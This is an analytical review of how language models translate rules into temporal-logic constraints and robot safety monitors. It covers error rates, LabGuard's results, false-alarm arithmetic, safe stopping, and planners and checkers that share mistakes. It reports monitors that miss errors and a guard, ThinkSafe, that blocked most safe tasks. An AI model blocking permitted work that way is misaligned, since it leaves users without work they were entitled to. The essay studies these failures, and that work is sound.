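The models did worst on an exception. The requirement was that manual override is allowed except under two conditions, here called e and h. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini wrote:

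□ ((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → ◯ p)

In this formula, a means that a certain control mode is active and p that override is permitted. The formula requires override to be available under normal conditions. When e or h is true, however, the left side is false, which makes the whole implication true whether or not anybody can override. The exception was the point of the requirement, and the formula doesn't enforce it. To forbid override in those cases, the specification needs something like:

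□ ((e ∨ h) → ¬p)

Across all six models, only 17% of the formulas for this requirement were correct. The same confusion in the tea example would turn "pour only when the cup is under the spout" into □ (cup_under_spout → pouring). That formula requires the robot to pour whenever the cup is under the spout and allows it to pour when the cup isn't there, so its verdicts on the first two traces are reversed.

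Another requirement was that only the person who started a call may talk and everyone else may only listen. Many formulas covered the speaker or the listeners but not both, and 27% were correct. The researchers had rated a requirement about retrying a failed setup until one of several things happens as hard, but every formula for it was correct. They suggest this is because its wording maps directly onto "if" and "until".

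Words about time cause trouble of their own. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, tested GPT-4o on requirements from two spacecraft systems. One of them said that a navigation system must average the angles from two modules unless it switches to a single module or the GPS signal returns. GPT-4o treated "unless" as a plain "and not". The difference is easier to see with a household rule, such as "after the smoke alarm sounds, stay still unless someone gives the all-clear". The two readings are:

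□ ((alarm ∧ ¬all_clear) → still)

□ (alarm → (still W all_clear))

If the alarm sounds for two seconds and then stops, the first formula lets the robot move again at once, while the second keeps it still until somebody gives the all-clear. The experts' reference formula for the spacecraft is also open to criticism, because it uses the ordinary "until", which requires one of the exceptions to happen, although the English doesn't.

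In another of their examples, a navigation output "will be set" to one of four values once a certain mode is active. The experts took this to mean "eventually", since the system needs time to work out which value applies. GPT-4o's formula requires the value to be set immediately, so a monitor using it would raise a false alarm whenever the computation took any time. The word "eventually" can also be lost before translation starts. English, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs*, asked GPT-4o only to replace some phrases in a sentence with placeholders, but it also smoothed the wording and dropped "eventually".

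"Eventually" can be far too lenient as well. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NEUROSTAR*, had Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5 translate Virginia's driving laws, refining the formulas over several rounds. One law requires drivers to pull over for an approaching emergency vehicle and stay there until it has passed. Without its clause about police officers, the resulting formula amounts to:

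□ (siren_approaching → ◇ (pulled_over ∧ (pulled_over W ¬siren_approaching)))

The paper presents this formula as an example of the system's strengths, with ◇ standing for "as quickly as traffic and highway conditions permit". But ◇ sets no time limit, so a driver who ignores the siren still satisfies the formula by parking at the roadside twenty minutes later, as many drivers do at the end of a trip.

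The paper's method of checking would not reveal this. For each of 106 laws, the researchers took one execution that the formula forbids and asked people whether the law forbids it too. People said yes for 89 of the laws. This tests for false alarms, but to find misses, the researchers would have to ask about executions that the formula permits, such as the one with the late parker.

### Right logic, wrong objects

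A formula can have the right structure and still be about the wrong things. English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *GinSign*, give the instruction to find a bookbag and then deliver it to shipping. Many systems translate it as:

◇ (prop_1 ∧ ◇ prop_2)

The order is right, but the placeholders still need to be grounded, or matched to the robot's vocabulary, which has "backpack" and "loading_dock" but not "bookbag" or "shipping". *GinSign* reports that systems without this step tend to produce formulas that don't match the intended ones once real objects and actions are involved. Its method reached 95.5% on grounded formulas, about 1.4 times the best earlier result.

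Tests often leave this step out. According to *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025), translation systems score almost perfectly on older test sets because those sets measure only the logic. Such tests cannot detect a mistake like the kettle of wine.

Grounding isn't always the hard part, though. GPT-4o identified 98.5% of the basic propositions in Ma and colleagues' spacecraft requirements but got more than half of the formulas wrong.

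A different problem arises when the vocabulary has no word for what the rule is about. Virginia's law on aggressive driving lists several kinds of behaviour, including speeding and following too closely. Saha and colleagues gave their models a library of 352 predicates, written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the resulting formula was simply:

□ ¬ego_aggressive_driving

This is hard to call wrong, but another program must decide whether the car is driving aggressively. Similarly, the formulas often omitted distances in feet and speeds in miles per hour, because the library had no predicates for them. These are coverage gaps, and so are exact time limits such as "respond within five seconds". Ma and colleagues excluded such limits from their test and consider them impossible to express in LTL.

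### How many well-formed formulas are correct

*Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard* is the title that Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026) chose for their study of LTL translation, and other studies of 2025 and 2026 bear it out. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) tested older models on sentences whose meaning depends on a context. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, tested newer ones on 5,900 sentences made from randomly generated formulas. The table combines some of their results with those for the spacecraft and software requirements:

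| Test | Model | Well-formed | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 spacecraft requirements | GPT-4o | 89.3% | 43.8% |
| | DeepSeek-V3 | 87.5% | 34.8% |
| Sentences with a context, five examples given | GPT-4o | 78.2% | 14.7% |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79.8% | 15.4% |
| 15 software requirements | GPT 5.2 | At least 97% | 83% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 97% | 75% |
| 5,900 generated sentences | GPT-5.5 | Not reported | 62.8% |
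| | Claude Opus 4.7 | Not reported | 67.7% |

The tests differ too much for the table to show a trend over time, but it does suggest that newer models rarely make syntax errors in LTL. Software can prevent those errors completely by letting the model choose only symbols that the grammar allows next. A well-formed formula can still have the wrong meaning. Of the outputs from the system that *NeuroNL2LTL* introduces, 93.7% were well-formed and 86.2% were also possible to satisfy and possible to violate, which excludes the most obvious nonsense, but only 27.8% were correct.

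Language models often get even the syntax wrong in less common languages. In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) tested them on TLA+, another language for describing how systems behave over time. At best, 26.6% of runs produced valid syntax and 8.6% passed an automatic check of the specification's behaviour. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and call specification the bottleneck. They cite a test in which 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a common planning language were correct. They rate the evidence for most of the field's main claims as very weak because each rests on one or two studies.

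The sentences Bayat and colleagues generated are harder than most household rules, because some come from formulas of up to 80 symbols that no one would say aloud. Accuracy fell as the formulas required larger automata and had more deeply nested operators, but the length of the English sentence mattered little. A short household rule with an exception inside a condition is therefore riskier than a long list of places to avoid.

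In the researchers' most relevant test for robots, they replaced the abstract propositions with coloured regions that a vehicle should visit or avoid. Opus 4.7 translated only 48.4% of these instructions correctly, which the researchers attribute to the extra work of grounding. GPT-5.4-mini had also reworded the instructions to sound natural, which may have changed the meaning of some.

### Rules that were faulty before translation

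Some sentences have no single correct translation, and a test then counts a reasonable reading as an error. Saha and colleagues found many such sentences when they checked four common test sets. One was an instruction to go first to A, then proceed to B and stay there. The reference formula allows the robot to pass through B on its way to A, but a reader could well take "first" to rule that out.

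The researchers removed 60 pairs of this kind from two of the sets. They also reworded seven sentences, some of which used "there" without making clear which place was meant. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5, each given five examples, then scored much better on average:

| Test set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Robot instructions | 86.2% | 93.4% |
| Sentences built from eight patterns | 76.5% | 97.4% |

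In the second set, most of the apparent translation errors came from sentences that could be read two ways. The 93.4% for robot instructions is far above the 48.4% for coloured regions, but the robot instructions average only nine words, and the models received a list of the propositions to use. The audit also found problems in the answer keys, including wrong reference formulas. In one set, 76 of the 100 test pairs also appeared in the training data.

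Whether a translation of an ambiguous sentence counts as wrong depends partly on how the test is designed. *LTLGuard* (2026) describes one evaluation as "ambiguity-intolerant" because it accepts only the reading that the expert had in mind. That is reasonable for a safety rule, since the robot has to follow what the person meant. But the score then depends on how clear the sentence is as well as how good the translator is.

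Bayat and colleagues provide another estimate of how much the source text matters. Language models had paraphrased their sentences, and people reviewed every paraphrase that none of the tested models had translated correctly. The reviewers rewrote 29.3% of all the paraphrases, which raised the average score by 9 to 11 points. The rewritten sentences make up about 22% of the whole test. Since the models had got none of them right before, the rise implies that they got between 40% and 50% right afterwards. Bad wording explains some of these failures, but the models still mistranslated at least half of the sentences after the rewrite.

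The same distinction applies to o1's mistakes, some of which may have come from the guidelines it was given. Banning all pouring is close to a literal translation of the guideline "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results", and Wang, Poskitt and Sun recommend writing more precise requirements for this reason. The collision rule was similarly incomplete if it didn't specify how a car should avoid an obstacle. In the candle and speed limit cases, o1 lost information it had been given, since the guideline mentioned a lit candle and the traffic law applied in every lane. The wine case falls in between, because the guideline referred to "objects that cannot be heated" without listing any, and people do heat wine to make mulled wine.

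The correct formula for the tea also has this kind of gap. A robot that keeps pouring into a full cup satisfies □ (pouring → cup_under_spout) at every moment, even though the tea overflows. The translation is correct, and a stronger model would produce the same formula. To prevent the spill, somebody has to add a requirement that the robot stop pouring when the cup is full.

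## What wrong constraints do to a robot's behaviour

Counting faulty formulas gives little idea of how they affect a robot, because one wrong constraint may never matter while another stops the robot twice a minute. Measuring the effect requires following a set of constraints from the written rules to the alarms. *LabGuard* does this for laboratory robots, though some of its results mean less than they seem to.

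### A laboratory rule as a form with six fields

LabGuard has a language model fill in a form instead of writing a formula. For the rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, a combination that releases chlorine gas, the completed form is:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Constraint type | Chemical incompatibility |
| Substances | HCl, NaClO |
| Action scope | Pour, transfer, mix |
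| State predicate | The destination container must not already hold an incompatible substance |
| Severity | High |
| Intervention | Block |

Ordinary software turns the form into a monitor without using a language model. The constraint type selects one of a fixed set of ready-made checks, the action scope determines when that check runs, and the substances and the predicate supply its parameters. When the robot is about to pour, the check looks up the liquid and the contents of the destination container in a table of incompatible substances, and the monitor blocks the action if the table lists that pair.

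The effect of an error depends on which field it is in. If "pour" is missing from the action scope, the check doesn't run when the robot pours acid into bleach. If the intervention is "log", the monitor records the accident but doesn't prevent it. The software sensibly rejects forms it cannot turn into a monitor, but the laboratory then has no check for that hazard unless somebody follows up the rejection.

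The researchers collected 203 rules from safety manuals, chemical hazard statements and similar sources, and reworded them to get 812 labelled examples. They used these to fine-tune Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Their best version, the hybrid, also uses simple pattern matching to find substance names.

### Thirteen hazards lost in translation, sixteen outside the format

The researchers then replayed 100 scripted scenarios, 70 of them unsafe and 30 safe, with monitors from different translators:

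| Source of the monitors | Unsafe scenarios caught (of 70) | Safe scenarios flagged (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 7 | 1 |
| Pattern matching alone | 34 | 9 |
| Fine-tuned model | 41 | 7 |
| Human-made labels | 54 | 4 |

The hybrid had the same totals as the fine-tuned model. Oddly, the first row lists seven scenarios as caught without any safety layer, so the monitors may be responsible for somewhat fewer catches than their totals suggest.

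Even perfect labels could not catch the remaining 16 unsafe scenarios, because they need kinds of check that LabGuard doesn't have, such as tracking the heat from a reaction. The 70 scenarios therefore divide as follows:

70 = 41 caught + 13 lost in translation + 16 outside the format

A better language model could recover at most 13 of the 29 misses. Catching the other 16 would require extending the format. The researchers chose the scenarios, so these shares don't apply to real laboratories, but running the same test with human-made labels is useful anywhere because it separates the model's errors from the limits of the format.

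Monitors built from human-made labels raised false alarms on 4 of the 30 safe scenarios, so those alarms came from the checks or the labels, not from the model. The model's translations added three more. At this rate, if one procedure in a hundred were unsafe, only about one alarm in 40 would be right.

### Much worse predicates, almost the same catch rate

In a harder test, the researchers trained the model on three of their four kinds of source and tested it on the fourth, repeating this until each kind had been held out once. The next table compares the results with those from a random split, where the test rules come from kinds of source that the model saw in training. Scope match is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Predicate match measures how closely a predicate's wording resembles the reference.

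| Translator | Rule sources | Scope match | Predicate match | Unsafe scenarios caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | Familiar | 93.8 | 87.5% | 58.6% |
| Hybrid | Unfamiliar | 76.5 | 20.4% | 58.2% |
| Pattern matching | Familiar | 68.3 | 54.2% | 48.6% |
| Pattern matching | Unfamiliar | 45.1 | 33.3% | 47.1% |
| Human-made labels | Not applicable | 100 | 100% | 77.1% |

On unfamiliar sources, the hybrid's predicate match dropped sharply, but its catch rate fell by only 0.4 points, or one extra miss over four rounds of 70 scenarios.

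Part of the explanation is that predicate match is a harsh measure. The researchers point out that it can score "temp > 80" and "80 < temp" as different, although they mean the same thing. Another table in the paper gives the hybrid's predicate match on unfamiliar sources as 36.7% rather than 20.4%, which would still be a steep fall.

Their main explanation is that knowing *when* a rule applies matters most. Once the right check runs at the right time, the ready-made code and the table of substances supply most of what the predicate should have contained. This is plausible for the acid rule. If the form names the right type, substances and actions, a garbled predicate may do no harm, because the check looks up the incompatibility in its own table.

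But the scope also got worse, and that hardly affected the catch rate either. With pattern matching, scope match fell by a third, from 68.3 to 45.1, while the catch rate fell by only 1.5 points. If scope mattered most, the catch rate should have fallen much further. The hybrid's scope match was 17 points higher on familiar sources than on unfamiliar ones, but its catch rate was only 0.4 points higher. The human-made labels scored another 6 points higher on scope match, and their catch rate was 18.5 points higher.

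The test therefore probably misses many of the translator's errors. Perhaps several rules cover the same scenario, so one correct monitor is enough. The 13 lost scenarios may also depend on a few rules or values that the model gets wrong regardless of its training data. Corrupting one field at a time in the human-made labels, and counting the scenarios that are no longer caught, could test these explanations.

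Either way, the result does not apply to systems where the model writes the check itself. In Code-as-Monitor, for example, the generated function is the whole check, and there is no table of known hazards to compensate if its condition is wrong.

### From 39.5% to 23.8%, compared with what?

The abstract of *LabGuard* reports that the system "reduces unsafe events from 39.5% to 23.8% after monitor compilation". Both figures are for a robot with monitors. The 39.5% is for monitors whose forms Qwen3-8B filled in without fine-tuning, and the 23.8% is for monitors from the hybrid. The abstract's wording suggests that the first figure is for a robot without monitors, but the table that the figures come from has no row for one, so it can't show how much monitoring helped.

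Untuned Qwen3-8B is also a weak translator. Unsafe events occurred in 34.2% of episodes with monitors from pattern matching alone, and in 32.4% with monitors from Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model without fine-tuning. The hybrid lowers the rate by 9 to 10 points compared with these monitors, and by 16 compared with those from untuned Qwen3-8B.

The comparison is evidence that translation quality affects behaviour. False interventions fell from 11.3% with the untuned model to 6.2% with the hybrid, and task success rose from 69.7% to 81.2%. But the results varied considerably between the four rounds, with standard deviations of 6 to 9 points for unsafe events.

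### When the monitor keeps the score

In LabGuard's main simulator runs, the safety layer itself logged the violations. This creates a problem for any claim about safety. Ignoring false alarms, the expected count is:

logged violations = real violations × share covered by a constraint × share of those detected

Suppose a robot commits two violations per episode and the monitor detects every violation its constraints cover. With a constraint for every hazard, the monitor logs both violations. With half of the constraints removed, it may log only one, and with no constraints it logs none, even though the robot behaves the same way in all three cases.

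LabGuard logged 0.2 to 0.6 violations per episode, depending on the task. The robot may have rarely broken a rule, or many violations may have gone uncounted because no constraint covered them. The same bias affects the 39.5% and 23.8% figures. Its direction is unclear because a poor translator may omit constraints, which lowers the count, or write overly strict ones, which raises it.

Task success is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the log. Success rates were higher with the safety layer than without it on all 14 tasks, and the average rose from 68.0% to 72.4%. Most of the gains on single tasks were smaller than the variation between runs, but a layer that often stopped the robot for no reason would be unlikely to raise success on every task.

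The researchers also set up a pouring task with a deliberately weak controller. With the safety layer, violations fell from 2.8 to 0.6 per episode, and success rose from 10% to 40%. The researchers describe the scoring as independent of the safety layer, but according to the appendix, it replayed each run through the same compiled checks. The runs with and without the safety layer are therefore comparable, but neither violation count includes hazards that the checks leave out.

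A filter on joint positions and speeds, whose limits the researchers had set in advance, contributed most to the improvement in this test. Alone, it reduced violations to 0.9, so much of the improvement didn't depend on translating any rules.

### One false alarm among many checks

A monitor repeats its check many times during a task, and one false alarm is enough to interrupt the robot. Let f be the probability that a single check raises a false alarm when nothing is wrong. The check then passes with probability 1 − f. If the checks are independent, all N of them pass with probability (1 − f)^N, so the probability of at least one false stop is:

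1 − (1 − f)^N

A monitor that checks five times a second during a 30-second walk makes 150 checks:

| False alarms per check (f) | Chance of a false stop in 150 checks |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.5% |
| 0.1% | 14% |
| 1% | 78% |

A detector that is right about harmless images 99% of the time would interrupt nearly four walks in five. To interrupt fewer than 5% of walks, it could raise at most one false alarm in about 2,900 checks. The buildup of false alarms over repeated checks may be why the tea-pouring robot did worse with DoReMi's monitor than with none. It also affects guards that check every action, such as ThinkSafe, which blocked most of the safe tasks in *RoboSafe*'s tests.

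Intervention rates per step can look reassuringly small for the same reason. LabGuard intervened in under 0.5% of control steps on every task, and in 0.31% for ordinary pouring. Episodes in the separate pouring test lasted about 500 steps. If ordinary pouring takes as long, LabGuard intervened about once or twice per episode on average.

But consecutive camera images are rarely independent. If glare hides the box in one image, it probably hides it in the next. Suppose the 150 checks fall into 15 groups of ten, and all the checks in a group give the same answer. There are then only 15 independent chances of an error, so with f = 1% the probability of a false stop drops from 78% to 14%.

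The remaining errors are harder to eliminate. Some systems, including an early version of DoReMi, stop the robot only after several alarms in a row. During two seconds of glare, one false alarm is almost certain to be followed by three more. If errors were independent, the probability of four in a row at f = 1% would be one in 100 million.

Measuring false alarms per execution is therefore better than calculating them from single checks. *OGAM* (2026) does this by setting its threshold on successful runs, and aims for the complete rule, which requires a violation to last for some time, to stop no more than 5% of them. On a physical robot, the monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) raised false alarms in 13% of successful attempts, although each task had only eight successful attempts.

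### How many false stops a robot can afford

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated when stopping a robot arm and restarting its task is worthwhile. Their monitors use signals such as a lack of progress, not conditions written by a language model, but the same accounting applies to any alarm that triggers a restart. Let p be the share of attempts that fail without a monitor and d the share of failures that the monitor catches. Stopping breaks even when the share of good runs with a false stop is:

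F = p/(1 − p) × d × (saving per caught failure) / (cost per false stop)

In one of their simulated settings, 13.7% of attempts failed and the monitor caught 88% of the failures. The researchers took one reset as their unit of cost and valued a typical successful run at 0.1 resets. A failed run went on until a time limit at step 220, and the monitor's alarm came at step 133 on average, so stopping saved 87 steps, or 0.09 resets. A false stop cost 1.24 resets, because the robot had to start again from scratch. The result is:

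F = 0.159 × 0.88 × 0.09 / 1.24 ≈ 1%

One false stop cancelled the benefit of about 14 correct ones. The monitor was tuned to stop 5% of good runs but stopped 7.25% of new ones, so using it was worse than having no monitor. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would be worth using only if it stopped no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of good runs, depending on the controller and on when the false stops came. A rule that used no sensors and stopped the robot at step 168 gave a better overall result than the monitor.

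These limits are so tight because every failure in the experiment was a timeout, which wasted only time. If catching a failure also saved glassware worth as much as one reset, the limit in the example would rise from 1% to about 12%, and the same monitor would be worth using. A laboratory could tolerate many more false stops from a monitor that prevents chlorine leaks.

The effect of a false alarm also depends on how the robot responds. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues had alarms trigger a short recovery routine instead of a reset, the overhead fell by a factor of 3 to 13. The arm paused, set down any object it held, pulled back and then carried on. With such a routine, a false alarm delays the robot by a few seconds instead of making it restart the attempt.

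### When stopping is itself dangerous

These calculations assume that stopping a robot is safe and only causes delay. That is a fair assumption for an arm bolted to a bench, but *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a legged robot may fall if it freezes mid-stride. The survey also describes the three kinds of stop in the industrial standard IEC 60204-1. The first cuts power at once, the second brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts power, and the third halts it but leaves the power on. A humanoid needs power to stay upright, so a specification that calls for a stop is incomplete unless it also states which kind.

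Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, tested how often a controlled stop would work. Their Unitree G1 humanoid carried an object from a cart to another place and put it down. The researchers sampled thousands of moments from such runs and simulated an emergency stop at each, in which the robot returned to a fixed standing pose. Roughly 30% of these stops ended in a fall or a collision.

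Most of the dangerous moments came while the robot was picking up or putting down the object. Typically, its legs stayed still and its upper body hit something as it moved to the standing pose. A hand can also hide the object from the camera at those moments, so false alarms are probably more common then too.

*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) describes a network trained to predict whether a stop would succeed. On the physical robot, it recognised 94.1% of the moments when stopping was unsafe but only 70.0% of those when it was safe. According to the paper, humanoids typically carry out a fixed manoeuvre without checking whether they can stop safely from their current position. ISO, the international standards body, is still drafting its safety requirements for industrial robots that have to balance.

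A machine that has stopped safely can still endanger others. Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, reports on a rule that penalises companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes.

Leaving a task unfinished can also be hazardous. SafeGate, the monitor that Obi and colleagues designed, can halt a robot permanently. If a false alarm triggers this halt while a stove is on, the monitor will reject even the action that turns the stove off. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists hazards that outlast a task as a separate kind of risk and recommends a final check that appliances are in a safe state. A halted robot needs permission to take the few actions such a check would require.

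One approach is to give the robot several responses to try in order. The system in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) first tries a safe stop, then backs up to an earlier state, then replans, and finally asks a person to take over. The paper argues that researchers should report how often a robot needs these responses as well as its collision rate, since a robot that is safe only because it keeps stopping isn't useful.

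### How a wrong verdict starts a loop

Many systems replan after an alarm instead of stopping, so a false alarm can cause the failure it signalled. Suppose the humanoid is carrying its box but the VLM classifies it as not carrying one. The planner then generates the instruction "pick up the box", and the robot may open its hands to carry it out, dropping the box. If the robot does manage to pick up the box again, the camera may have the same poor view as before, and the VLM may repeat its mistake and trigger another replan.

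If errors are independent, such a loop ends by itself. When each attempt has a probability q of a false alarm, the robot needs 1/(1 − q) attempts on average to finish without one. For the 30-second walk, that is 1.2 attempts at f = 0.1% and 4.5 at f = 1%. But if the error comes from the camera angle or the constraint itself, it can recur on every attempt, and the robot may never finish.

In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) studied how much error a robot can tolerate in the detector that decides when a step is complete. Performance held up when the detector made a moderate number of mistakes but dropped sharply when it made many. A detector that repeats the same mistake at every attempt is probably harder to tolerate than one that errs occasionally.

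Current models do get stuck repeating the same call. *SCOPER* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten VLMs on 870 simulated household tasks in which the models had to judge from images whether each action had worked. About a third of the failed episodes contained the same call at least three times in a row, and the share was similar for GPT-6 Astra, the best model tested, and the small models. Misjudged outcomes are only part of the cause. When the researchers told the models truthfully whether the last action had worked, success rose by 7 to 12 points, but 22% to 26% of the remaining failures still contained repeated calls.

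They also tested what checking does with and without a limit on retries, using Qwen3.8-27B. The checks consisted of a verifier that compared images from before and after each action, together with a memory of what remained to be done:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No additions | 18.5% |
| Limits on exploration and retries only | 22.4% |
| Memory and verification only | 23.9% |
| Both | 37.3% |

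Memory and verification made the robot less likely to quit early, but without limits it used up its allowance of calls in 56.1% of episodes, compared with about 42% without any additions. Adding limits reduced this to 35.9%, and the limits themselves ended another 6.5% of episodes. A check that makes the robot try again is much more useful if there is also a rule for when to stop. The complete system helped GPT-6 Astra much less, adding 4.8 points.

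*Bridging Task Planning and Execution for Language-Conditioned Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) describes a more graded response for two-armed robots. Its VLM can answer "uncertain" as well as "satisfied" or "violated", and the system makes a limited number of further attempts before treating an uncertain answer as a failure. If a failure occurs during a step, the system first tries to repair that step by repeating it or changing how the robot grips the object. The model that chooses the change can use a record of what the robot has already tried, which makes it less likely to propose the same grip again. The system aborts when it has no options left within the allowed number of attempts.

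Another way to avoid loops is to check less often. In *Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning* (2026), signals from the robot's body, rather than a timer, trigger the VLM's check that a step is complete. If the VLM doesn't confirm completion, the robot keeps working until a time limit, so a wrong "no" causes a delay rather than a new plan. A wrong "yes" is worse, because it ends the step too early and can spoil the steps that follow. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, two checks have a 2% chance of at least one, compared with 78% for 150 checks. But if a box falls between two checks, the fall goes undetected until the next one.

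## When the plan and the constraint share a mistake

A monitor can detect a mistake only if the mistake makes the robot violate a constraint. If the planner misunderstands an instruction and the constraint is based on the same misunderstanding, the robot can do the wrong thing and still satisfy the constraint.

### A tower built upside down

Suppose that somebody tells a robot arm to stack three blocks "with red on green and green on blue". Blue belongs at the bottom. The planner instead places the colours in the order in which the sentence mentions them. Like DoReMi's planner, it writes a constraint with each step:

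| Step | Constraint from then on |
|---|---|
| Put red on the base | red on base |
| Put green on red | green on red |
| Put blue on green | blue on green |

If the arm drops the green block, "green on red" fails and the robot repairs the tower. But the tower ends up upside down with all three constraints true if the arm drops nothing, even with a perfect camera. If a person rebuilt the tower in the right order, "green on red" would be false, and the planner would start undoing the correction by putting the green block back on the red one.

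Planners sometimes put steps in the wrong order. *VerifyLLM* (2025) reports three types of plan error for every model it tested, and order errors are one of them.

### How much gets through

A misreading goes undetected when the planner makes it and the check then misses it:

undetected errors = planner's error rate × chance that the check misses, given a planner error

Suppose the planner misreads 5% of instructions and the check independently misses 10% of those errors. Then 0.5% of instructions go wrong unnoticed. But a sentence that confuses the planner may well confuse the constraint writer too. If shared causes raise the miss rate to 60%, 3% of instructions go wrong unnoticed. These figures are illustrative.

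Testers need to measure the miss rate on plans that the planner itself got wrong. They might instead shuffle the steps of good plans and find that a check misses 10% of the damaged ones. That 10% isn't the second factor in the formula, because shuffling has nothing to do with how hard the instruction was to understand.

### Specifications that copied a fault

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, measured a similar effect in software. They collected 1,403 C programs that people had written for programming contests, 903 of them faulty. A model wrote a formal specification from a program and the contest's description of the task, with no hint about whether the program was correct. Software called Frama-C then tried to prove that the program met the specification.

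A proof that a faulty program meets a faithful specification should fail. When a faulty program passed, the researchers used test cases to classify its specification as *weak*, meaning it allowed too much, or *misled*, meaning it matched the program's faulty behaviour.

| Model | Misled | Weak | Faulty programs passed (of 903) | Correct programs passed (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 6 | 33 | 126 |
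| GPT-5.4-mini | 48 | 35 | 83 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 36 | 33 | 69 | 78 |

All three models were misled more often than they were merely too lax, but the difference is clear only for GPT-5.5. The automatic labels agreed only moderately with human judgements on a sample of 150 specifications, so DeepSeek's 36 to 33 is effectively a tie.

Few programs passed, whether faulty or correct. GPT-5.4-mini's specifications passed 9% of the faulty programs and 15% of the correct ones, so a pass was weak evidence that a program was right. Each model wrote specifications that the researchers could classify as faithful for only about a quarter of the faulty programs. The simplest programs, which had no branches, are probably the closest in complexity to a robot constraint. GPT-5.4-mini's specifications passed 29 of the 72 faulty programs in this group, and 17 of those specifications were misled.

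The mechanism plausibly applies to robots too, because a planner that writes a constraint beside its own step has both the instruction and a possibly faulty answer in its context, and it can fit the constraint to the answer. But the rates can't be carried over. Contest problems are more precise than "tidy the table", and Frama-C has to prove a property for every possible input, while a monitor evaluates one run. The researchers had also switched off the models' thinking mode. The faults were other people's, whereas DoReMi's planner would be working from its own mistake, which may be harder to detect.

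### Hiding the plan from the constraint writer

If a faulty answer misleads the model, one remedy is to keep it out of the prompt. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis tested this remedy on five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, in *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026). They had the models write programs, kept faulty ones, and then asked the models for tests. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written before any code. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not remove the effect.

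Hiding the code lowered the miss rate from 86% to 75%. Both rates are high partly because the researchers chose the least obvious fault available for each task. Even so, starting afresh from the same description leaves most of the problem unsolved.

The faulty answer also has to be removed from the prompt completely. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) tested 11 models on faults from real Java projects. One faulty method was supposed to treat two texts as equal if they had the same content, but it returned "false" when the program stored them as different types. A model that saw this code wrote a test requiring "false". Adding a description of the intended behaviour helped little while the code was still in the prompt, so the researchers replaced the code with the description.

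Wang and colleagues found much the same when they had models reason from the requirement before showing them the program. The number of faithful specifications for faulty programs rose only from 676 to 680 across the three models. Rounds of feedback and revision raised the total to 799, but GPT-5.5's count fell slightly during the revisions.

In the tower example, a constraint writer given the instruction but not the plan could write "at the end, green is on blue and red is on green". The upside-down tower would then fail the check, if the writer understood the instruction. But this writer could not produce conditions for single steps, such as "robot holds box", because only the plan shows when they apply. A robot therefore needs step conditions from the planner to catch dropped blocks, and separately written goal conditions to catch misread instructions.

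RoboGuard hides the user's prompt from its guard model to protect the model from manipulation. This works for standing rules such as "do not harm people", but it would not help with the tower, because the right order appears only in the instruction.

### Asking a different model

Another remedy is to have a second model check the plan. In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025), a judge model reads a household robot's plan and flags steps that look redundant, irrelevant or contradictory. The planner revises the plan until the judge has no more objections or the process reaches its round limit. The judge uses no images or simulator. The plan for the upside-down tower is coherent, so a judge could catch the error only by noticing that the plan conflicts with the instruction. If the judge misreads the instruction in the same way as the planner, it will approve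 the plan.

Different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

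These percentages are not miss rates. They cover only cases in which both models are wrong, whereas the miss rate is the share of the planner's errors that the checker also makes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that fills this gap. Let p be the planner's error rate, c the checker's overall error rate and ρ the correlation between their errors:

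both wrong = pc + ρ √(p(1 − p) c(1 − c))

For p = 5% and c = 10%:

| Correlation ρ | Both wrong | Share of planner errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% | 44% |
| 0.36 | 2.9% | 57% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5.0% | 100% |

The two middle rows use correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured. They had 15 open-weight models judge true and false statements, and used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. The 60% in the earlier illustration corresponds to a correlation of 0.38, so it is plausible, although judging statements is a different task from writing constraints.

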